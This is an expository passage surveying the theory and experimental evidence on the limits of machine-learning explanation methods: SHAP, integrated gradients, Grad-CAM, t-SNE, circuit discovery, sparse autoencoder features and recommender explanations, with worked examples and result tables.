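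Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, started from a different list of conditions, which replaces symmetry and linearity with consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, the input's attribution must not fall. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness from restricted versions of consistency and symmetry together with the other two conditions.

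### What the conditions leave open

All these proofs start from a given value function, the rule for scoring an example with missing inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which rule to use.

Suppose a recommender gives a film 4 points if the user has watched *Alien* and ignores everything else. Half the users have watched both *Alien* and *Solaris*, and the other half have watched neither. For a user who has watched both, *Alien* gets credit for all 4 points and *Solaris* gets none if a missing film counts as 0. Another common rule averages the scores of real users who match the known part of the history. The average is 2 when nothing is known and rises to 4 once either film is known to have been watched. Learning about the second film adds nothing, so each film gets 1 point of credit, although the recommender never uses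 *Solaris*. Missingness doesn't prevent this because it applies to the value function, not to the model.

The first rule suits a developer who wants to know what the model computes, and the second suits someone who wants to know what they can infer about the score from a history. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several such rules and finds that their attributions differ enough to make the uniqueness result "meaningless". It proposes Baseline Shapley, which has its own uniqueness theorem, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

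Settling on a rule doesn't make Shapley values informative for every model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average 0. Leaving out any input makes the average product 0, so only the complete set has a nonzero value, and every input gets an equal share of it. For inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the product is 20 and each input gets 6.67.

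### The impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what the model would do if an input changed a little. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing. The methods in this family have two properties:

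complete: Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − the average of f over the baseline inputs

linear: if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then φⱼ is the attribution that xⱼ would get from fⱼ alone

"Linear" describes the explanation method here, and the model can have any shape.

When a model has a single input, completeness determines that input's attribution. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0), which does not depend on the model's slope at 1.

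| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | If the input rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 4x up to 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

The first two models have the same attribution but respond in opposite directions. The first and third behave identically from 0.5 upwards but have different attributions. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the input raises the output, and an attribution of 0 doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

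The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, then construct a model with both. They adjust the model farther from the input until the average over the baseline gives the chosen attribution. When there are many input features, the model can depend on just one of them. Linearity and completeness then give the others an attribution of 0, which reduces the proof to the one-dimensional case.

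The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must have room to vary, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image usually meets the baseline condition, as does a training set with one sufficiently different example. Second, the class of possible models must include the bent ones. Networks that replace negative totals with zero compute functions made of straight pieces, so a reasonably large one can produce the necessary bends.

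Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the output rises or falls. The user has a worst-case chance of being right among the rising models, and another among the falling models. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always answering "rises" (1 + 0) already reaches that limit.

### Where the theorem stops

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for the whole class of models, but attributions could still be informative for most trained networks. The result does not apply to linear models, because dividing the attribution by the input's distance from the baseline gives the slope.

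Gradients also avoid this limitation if the question concerns a small enough change to the input, because they measure the slope at the input and do not depend on the baseline. They can fail for larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2. They draw a from a bell curve centred on 0, and use an input of 1 and a baseline on which xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1. The attribution and the slope then differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time, even though these models are too simple for the main theorem to apply.

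Viewing histories also fall outside the theorem, which covers continuous inputs. Its proof would extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a film is either watched or not. There is still a smaller counterexample for viewing histories. If the score is −a + 2ab, a user who has watched both films has a score of 1. The Shapley value of *Alien* is −1 plus half of 2, or 0, yet deleting *Alien* lowers the score to 0. Deleting a film can therefore change the score even when its attribution is 0.

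### From theorem to trained networks

To find out whether real training helps, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three standard image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks for each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. To get the true answers, they moved one input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and ran the network again. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which way the output changed and whether it was unusually sensitive to that input.

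SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test treated single pixels as the inputs and sampled ten of them for each calculation. People rarely use a heatmap to learn about one pixel, so the image results provide little evidence about whether a bright region matters.

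The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and run the model on changed inputs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L times the input. If the developer tries n random changes and looks for a large enough effect, the chance of finding one that exists is at least

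1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. A developer who only wants to know what happens when a particular patch of background replaces the watermark needs one extra run.

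*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves a more optimistic theorem. Attributions would be optimal on ten common measures of faithfulness if, for every selection of deletions, the sums of the deleted inputs' attributions correlated as closely as possible with the effects of deleting them. The theorem assumes that such attributions exist, but with ordinary correlation the toy recommender has none. Deleting *Alien*, *Blade Runner* or both lowers the score by 5, 4 or 6 respectively, and only attributions in the ratio 2 to 1 correlate perfectly with these three effects. If the selection is instead deleting *Alien*, deleting *Blade Runner* and deleting nothing, the ratio has to be 5 to 4.

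### What theorems add about t-SNE

Theorems from 2018 and 2019 guarantee that if the data has sufficiently well-separated round clusters, a t-SNE map will show them. The reverse doesn't hold, because *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* proves that any clustered map could also have come from data with almost no separation.

The reason is that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Each term in t-SNE's similarity formula becomes

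exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × exp(−C / 2σ²)

and the last factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 2 units apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns 1 and 4 into 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The clusters have nearly disappeared, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps as before.

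Adding a constant in this way requires nearly as many dimensions as there are points. 10,000 photographs would need 9,999 dimensions, but a ResNet-50 embedding has only 2,048, so the exact construction can't occur there. Random noise can approximate this effect, because in many dimensions it adds about the same amount to every squared distance. Ignoring that amount can help when noise hides real clusters.

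A related theorem implies that two datasets with almost identical distances between points can produce completely different maps. In one demonstration, 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions appeared as two groups until the researchers added one point at the centre. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two groups disappeared from the map. The map from principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions where it varies most, barely changed. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, but several added points could distort its clusters.

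The paper also proves that t-SNE can't show how extreme an outlier is. When there are many points, the plot can't separate one point from the others by more than about 3.3 times the others' width, however far away it is in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. A developer using t-SNE to find unusual X-rays could miss them for the same reason.

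*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) adds a more extreme case, in which the best map squeezes all the points into a tiny area as the numbers of points and dimensions grow. The theorem assumes a constant width σ, whereas the usual software adjusts σ for each point. These theorems don't imply that a particular map of a trained network is wrong, because the network's embeddings may well form strong clusters.

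### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that reproduces a particular behaviour. Like an attribution graph, a circuit diagram can seem to show the only mechanism responsible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether there is only one, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

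One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One checks for "A or B" and excludes "A and B", while another checks for "A without B" or "B without A". Researchers found 85 circuits in the network that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each circuit was consistent with about 536 different sequences of logical steps.

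Enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Those layers were only three units wide, so the result doesn't establish what happens in a full-sized classifier.

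Researchers can also start with a hypothetical algorithm and look for it in the network. They match the algorithm's variables to the network's activity, swap that activity between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any network passes this test for any algorithm that gives the same outputs, provided that the network's layers keep different inputs distinct and can still produce every output. Passing the test is then no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. In an experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights.

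Allowing only linear matches avoids this problem but assumes that networks store variables linearly. That assumption has some empirical support but no proof. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained language model, although there are examples in small networks trained on artificial tasks.

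Different circuits may also be interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for the same task, copying a word fragment from earlier in the text, but the fragments ranged from common to rare. The circuits had different connections, yet those found with rare fragments generally worked on common ones and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect separate mechanisms, as they did in small networks that used two.

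Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got less reassuring results when searching for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an older language model, uses to work out which person a sentence refers to. He varied the search settings, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common result placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it mainly in the late layers. The circuits also behaved differently, so they weren't interchangeable.

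The two studies may disagree because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method and studied only one model and one task. Mahale's circuits weren't arbitrary, though, since descriptions of where the behaviour was located and how widely it was spread disagreed in 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits, compared with 42% for random circuits.

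*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small study of three language models, tested every subset of 12 selected units. One question required two steps, from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Replacing the units' activity with values from a question about the hero changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", and in one model, replacing four of the 12 units was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 units changed the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

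## Experiments that test heatmaps and representation pictures against the model

The impossibility theorem does not establish how well attribution methods work on the networks people train. Researchers can't check this directly because nobody has a correct heatmap for an ordinary network to compare with. Instead, they test what should follow if a heatmap describes the network. For example, the heatmap should change when the network does, and covering the input regions it highlights should change the output.

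### Randomising the weights

Some published heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in a photograph without using a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether heatmaps depend on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and made a new heatmap after each step. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

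The two tests used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture no matter how many layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by Grad-CAM's, did too.

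Integrated gradients had a mixed result because, with a black baseline, it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. If a trained network's average gradients are 2, 1, −1 and 3, the attributions are 0, 0.9, −0.8 and 0. If a random network's are −1, −1, 1 and 2, the attributions are 0, −0.9, 0.8 and 0. The two sets of attributions differ only in sign, so their heatmaps of absolute values are identical. Adebayo and colleagues saw a similar effect with a photograph of a bird, whose outline stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation even though the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

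Later researchers questioned what a failure means, since an image of a digit contains nothing but the digit and even an untrained network's heatmap might reasonably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks in which the heatmaps of trained and untrained networks ought to differ. They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It passed on such tasks as well as the plain gradient did, although Yona and Greenfeld relied on example pictures for the comparison.

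Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of 0, so this factor is close to 0 and they pass easily, although neither contains any information about the network. The scoring therefore favours noisy methods, and gradients in deep networks are noisy.

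Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues then compared the same methods in a test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation, which had done badly under randomisation, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rank methods by the randomisation test alone.

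The randomisation test can still expose a gross failure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to SplitLRP, a method that first rewrites the network as the difference of two functions. Randomising the last three layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, left the pixel ranking virtually unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. But passing the test may mean very little. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised every layer of ResNet-50, the output no longer depended on any part of the image. LIME and one version of SHAP then gave completely flat maps, which are assigned a similarity of 0 only by convention.

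Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, trained a small network to recognise the hand signs of the Bangla alphabet. Its Grad-CAM maps passed a randomisation test, losing all resemblance to the hand when the researchers randomised the network's final stage and output layer. But they judged this by eye, and Grad-CAM takes its feature maps from that same final stage, so a large change was likely in any case.

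Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, ran a more careful test of integrated gradients on a weather-forecasting network, which predicts quantities such as temperature instead of classes. They randomised all the weights with five different seeds and, as a control, measured how similar the maps of two random networks were. The trained network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than the random networks' maps resembled one another, both for 50 forecasts chosen at random and for 50 with especially large errors. This is good evidence that the maps depend on what the network learned, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can pass such checks and still be useless for the task at hand.

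### Removing the highlighted parts

A deletion test removes an image's pixels in order of attribution, from highest to lowest, and runs the classifier after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability of the class should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. For a probability that starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.1, the area is 0.40 if the probability has dropped to 0.3 halfway through, and 0.65 if it is still at 0.8. An insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

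Ahmed and Syfullah ran the deletion and insertion tests on 200 images of hand signs. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area under the curve of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order (lower is better). Inserting them gave 0.888, compared with 0.605 (higher is better). Grad-CAM++, a variant that drew smaller, sharper spots on the fingers, did worse on both tests, with 0.110 and 0.774, apparently because the network used the whole hand.

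The usual objection, as with occlusion, is that the altered images are unlike any training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addressed this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every image with a constant value and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, even though it was trained on such images, the missing pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image couldn't supply.

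Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which required 120 rounds of training. That was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. Several popular methods did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), also using CIFAR-10, removed the 70% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, and the retrained network was as accurate as the original. The same happened with Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP, but not with Grad-CAM.

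A bad ROAR score doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful, because the score comes from a retrained network, not the one the heatmap explains. For example, a classifier might diagnose pneumonia purely from a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray, and a faithful heatmap would highlight that mark. Once the mark is removed from the training data, a new network learns to use the lungs instead and may do just as well. If it does, the faithful heatmap scores badly. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) argues more generally that ROAR can misjudge importance whenever a subset of correlated features is enough for the right answer.

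ROAR also has a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found. The CIFAR-10 researchers had already seen this when they smoothed their own method's heatmaps and its score rose to about the level of Grad-CAM's. Smoothing uses only the heatmap, so it can't have added any information about the network. A likely reason for the bias is that scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, while a missing blob can remove a whole object. ROAD, a faster successor that avoids retraining by filling the gaps less conspicuously, has the same bias.

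Another option is to keep the original network and add controls. Lucatelli and colleagues replaced weather inputs with their average values from the training data, following the order given by integrated gradients, a random order, or an order based on input size. Integrated gradients found the influential inputs better than either control. The researchers left one input unchanged, the earlier value of the quantity being forecast at the same place, because the network copies that value straight to its output and any ranking that happened to put it first would have looked faithful.

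### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined how much such choices affect the verdict. The study used 1,022 MRI samples from a public challenge, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Each sample showed one breast and was labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The classifier was a vision transformer that processes the scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. It was right 57% of the time. It did better at separating malignant scans from the rest, ranking a malignant scan above a non-malignant one about 81% of the time.

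The researchers made heatmaps with seven methods, then deleted patches in steps of 5% and recorded the area under the confidence curve. They hid the patches in four ways. Three replaced them with a fixed brightness that was far darker than any test image, far brighter than any test image, or equal to the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch, so it needs no replacement value.

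| Order of deletion | Extreme black | Darkest value in scan | Extreme white | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Lower scores are better. With extreme black patches, Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat a random order by 0.176 and HiResCAM did so by 0.095. Both tests used the same heatmaps and classifier. Black patches seem to have disrupted the classifier's predictions wherever they fell, which hid the differences between good and bad maps.

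Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking changes with patch colour. Gradient Attention Rollout is narrowly first for black patches, and Grad-CAM is first for white ones. This evidence is weaker, because the gaps between the two methods are much smaller than their confidence intervals. So is the evidence that Gradient Attention Rollout leads when only the first 30% of deletions count (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM leads on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), for the same reason.

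A larger reversal came from comparing the methods on heatmaps that are the same for every class. Some attention-based methods produce only such heatmaps, whereas Grad-CAM explains one class at a time and can use what distinguishes it. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Attention from the transformer's last layer scored 0.407. Grad-CAM therefore beats plain attention when it can explain the predicted class, but loses when both must produce one map for all classes. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that this simple averaging is the best approach.

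The study covers one classifier of moderate accuracy and a small test set. GMAR's figures also need checking, since the paper gives it a score of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another for what appears to be the same test. Elisha and colleagues, however, found consistent trends for their contrastive heatmaps whether they replaced pixels with black, blur or noise. The breast study's black and white values lay well outside the range of its scans, which may explain part of the difference. A deletion score can't be interpreted without knowing what replaced the deleted pixels and how deleting pixels in a random order scored under the same conditions.

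### Planting a shortcut

A tester can get closer to knowing the correct heatmap by deciding in advance what the network will learn. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Each was 99% accurate. Both networks received the same kind of image, so a faithful method had to highlight different parts of it for each network. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both did so in the published examples.

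Julius Adebayo and other colleagues used the same idea in 2020 when they deliberately built a fault into a classifier by training it on pictures of cats and dogs in which the background gave away the answer. Several heatmap methods showed that the classifier relied on the background, but they were much less helpful for finding training images with wrong labels.

In these experiments the tester knew where to look. A second study by Adebayo's group, published in 2022, examined what happens when the tester doesn't. The researchers planted a text tag, a stripe or a background blur in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, so that the artefact predicted the label. They tested heatmaps, concept activation vectors and lists of influential training examples. None was effective when the tester didn't know what the artefact was. Blur was especially hard to find because a heatmap can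 highlight a tag in the corner but can't show that the background is out of focus. Some heatmaps also wrongly highlighted the artefact for a model that didn't depend on it.

A developer who already suspects that the classifier relies on the tag can erase the tag and run the classifier again, so they hardly need a heatmap. Heatmaps would be most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, such as those that researchers later found in published medical models, but in this study they did worst on unsuspected shortcuts.

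Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by comparing visualisations of normally trained networks with those of networks trained to behave abnormally. The visualisations could reveal stark abnormalities but often not subtle ones, and they often failed to show which images contained the cue that caused the abnormal behaviour. None of these tests involved a developer trying to conceal something, and researchers have shown that models can be built to produce misleading explanations.

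Without a planted shortcut, an odd heatmap is hard to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained 11 networks on three collections of images in which people had outlined the relevant region. In one collection, the task was to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. For each X-ray, they took the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels, as many as the outline contained, and calculated the share that fell inside the outline. The outlines cover 1.4% of the image on average, so a random ranking would score about the same. The heatmaps scored between 0.9% and 3.3%, although most of the networks detected the condition fairly well.

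Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the outlined region. The heatmaps may also have been unfaithful, or too coarse for such small targets, which the researchers mention. The score measures agreement with an expert, so it can't show whether a network relied on the wrong region or the heatmap misrepresented what the network used.

### How often methods disagree

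The same experiment shows how much the choice of method matters when the network stays fixed. The table gives the scores for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Feature permutation, the only method in the table not yet described, swaps a patch with the patch at the same position in other images and measures how much the network's performance drops.

| Images | Feature permutation | Grad-CAM | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Random ranking (approximate) |
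|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 34.7% | 21.9% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 18% |
| Cats and dogs | 30.9% | 36.0% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 30% |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

Feature permutation agreed best with the experts and Grad-CAM agreed least on the COVID-19 X-rays, but the order was reversed on the cat and dog images. These differences in score also set a minimum for how much the methods disagree with each other. If one method's top pixels include 12.8 percentage points more of the outlined region than another's, at least 12.8% of its top pixels must be missing from the other's selection. The disagreement could be much larger, because two methods can have the same score while highlighting different pixels. Larger networks didn't reliably score higher than smaller ones.

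In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues measured how much explanation methods disagree by applying six of them, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to the same predictions. They calculated what share of the most important inputs two methods had in common. If two lists of five inputs share two, the agreement is 40%. Stricter versions of the measure also require the shared inputs to have the same rank or the same sign. The methods often disagreed on text, photographs and tables of personal data.

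Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Deletion and Shapley values gave different scores in the earlier film examples because they make different comparisons. But a doctor who sees only one heatmap can't tell that another standard method would have highlighted something else.

Methods that highlight the same region can still differ in how faithfully they reflect the model. In the breast study, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, but their deletion scores across the test set differed widely. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores but produced visibly different maps for scans without a lesion. A developer also can't simply use a metric to pick the best method, because different measures of faithfulness often produce conflicting results for the same heatmaps, as Guo and colleagues point out.

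### Testing pictures of internal representations

Researchers have begun to apply similar tests to the features that sparse autoencoders find. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues replaced the trained weights in transformers from a family of language models with random ones, then trained autoencoders on the resulting activity. A language model described each feature, and an automated test measured how well the description predicted which texts would activate the feature. The scores were similar for random and trained networks.

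These descriptions may have been accurate. A random network still receives real text, and some of the text's structure survives the random layers, so a feature may respond reliably to a particular word. Similarly, the outline of the bird in a randomised network's heatmap came from the photograph, not from anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues did find that features from random networks mostly corresponded to individual words, while those from trained networks included more abstract patterns, especially in later layers. A high average score for the descriptions is therefore weak evidence of what training added, and anyone who reports one should also report the score for a randomised copy of the network. The experiment used language models, so the size of the effect may differ in image classifiers and recommenders.

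The features also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, a language model, with different random starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across runs. A feature that appears in just one run may still describe something real in the network, but the dictionary can't be a complete and unique list of the network's concepts.

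For embeddings, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that highlights the parts of an image responsible for its distance from another image in the embedding space. When researchers shuffled the network's weights layer by layer from the top, the rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.09 at the first step. When they started from the bottom, it fell to 0.30. Shuffling single layers gave less uniform results, and for one layer the correlation stayed at 0.92, so the map hardly depended on that layer's weights. These figures come from one pair of images, a bee and a fly, and don't establish how the method behaves in general.

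Feature visualisation needs a different test because the optimised picture is itself an input to the network. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues fed such pictures back into an ordinary image classifier and compared the activity in each layer with the activity that photographs caused. If the picture for a class shows how the network recognises that class, the two should be similar in the layers before the output. The optimised pictures activated the right output unit, but through different processing. In much of the network, they and photographs of the same class produced activity no more alike than photographs of different classes did.

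Geirhos and colleagues also proved that such pictures can reliably predict a unit's behaviour only if the unit computes a function from a very restricted set, which excludes neural networks in general. Developers can use their comparison of activity to check individual pictures. To test the claim that a unit detects dogs, a developer can measure whether the optimised picture activates the same earlier units as real photographs of dogs, and can discount the picture as evidence if it doesn't.

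## Experiments that test recommender explanations and displayed paths

Deletion tests are easier to run on recommenders than on image classifiers. A tester can delete a film from a viewing history by changing a 1 to a 0, whereas deleting part of an image requires choosing a replacement, such as a grey patch or a blur. The tester deletes films in the order the explanation ranks them, reruns the recommender and notes how far the recommended film has fallen in the ranking. Paths and written reasons are harder to test because often no single input corresponds to a statement such as "Ridley Scott directed both films".

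### Deleting films from a history

Barkan and colleagues score an explanation in four ways. Let x be the user's history, x₋ the history without the K films that the explanation ranks highest, and x₊ a history of only those K films:

POS = 1 if the recommended film still ranks in the top r with x₋, otherwise 0

DEL = f(x₋) / f(x)

INS = f(x₊) / f(x)

CDCG = 1 / log₂(1 + the film's rank with x₋)

A faithful explanation should have a high INS and low values for the other three. CDCG is 1 for a film that stays in first place, 0.5 for one that falls to third and 0.33 for one that falls to seventh.

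In the toy example, deleting either *Alien* or *Blade Runner* is enough to move *The Martian* out of first place. An explanation that ranks *Notting Hill* highest does worse, because deleting that film raises *The Martian*'s score. A test based on rank therefore identifies the bad explanation but can't show which of the two science-fiction films mattered more.

Barkan and colleagues compared SPINRec with other explainers on three kinds of recommender. Matrix factorisation multiplies user and item embeddings, a variational autoencoder compresses the user's history and reconstructs scores for the whole catalogue, and neural collaborative filtering adds a multi-layer network to matrix factorisation. The table shows how often the recommended item stayed in the top five, averaged over the steps of a deletion sequence. Lower values are better. FIA explains recommendations using influence functions,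 and the similarity method ranks the items in the history by their similarity to the recommended item.

| Explainer | MovieLens, factorisation | MovieLens, autoencoder | MovieLens, neural | Yahoo Music, factorisation | Yahoo Music, autoencoder | Yahoo Music, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 | 0.246 | 0.280 | 0.238 |
| Plain integrated gradients | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.256 | 0.320 | 0.250 |
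| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 | 0.263 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 | 0.282 | 0.393 | 0.267 |
| Similarity | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 | 0.331 | 0.402 | 0.456 |
| SHAP on ten clusters | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.605 | 0.561 |

SPINRec came first in all six columns. Its lead over the best rival ranges from 0.008 to 0.045 and is largest for the autoencoder. Barkan and colleagues attribute the larger gains to some recommenders learning more from the films a user has not watched. But SPINRec generates about ten maps and keeps the one that scores best on a test of this type, while its rivals generate only one each. A fairer comparison would select from ten candidate maps for every method. The researchers' online repository has results for a third collection, from Pinterest.

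SHAP probably did badly because it scored clusters of films, which leaves the order within each cluster arbitrary. The published tables include no random ordering for comparison, so they don't show how much better than chance any method is. The similarity method is a useful substitute, since it needs no information about how the recommender reacts to changes in the history. It beat SHAP in all six columns and LIME in four.

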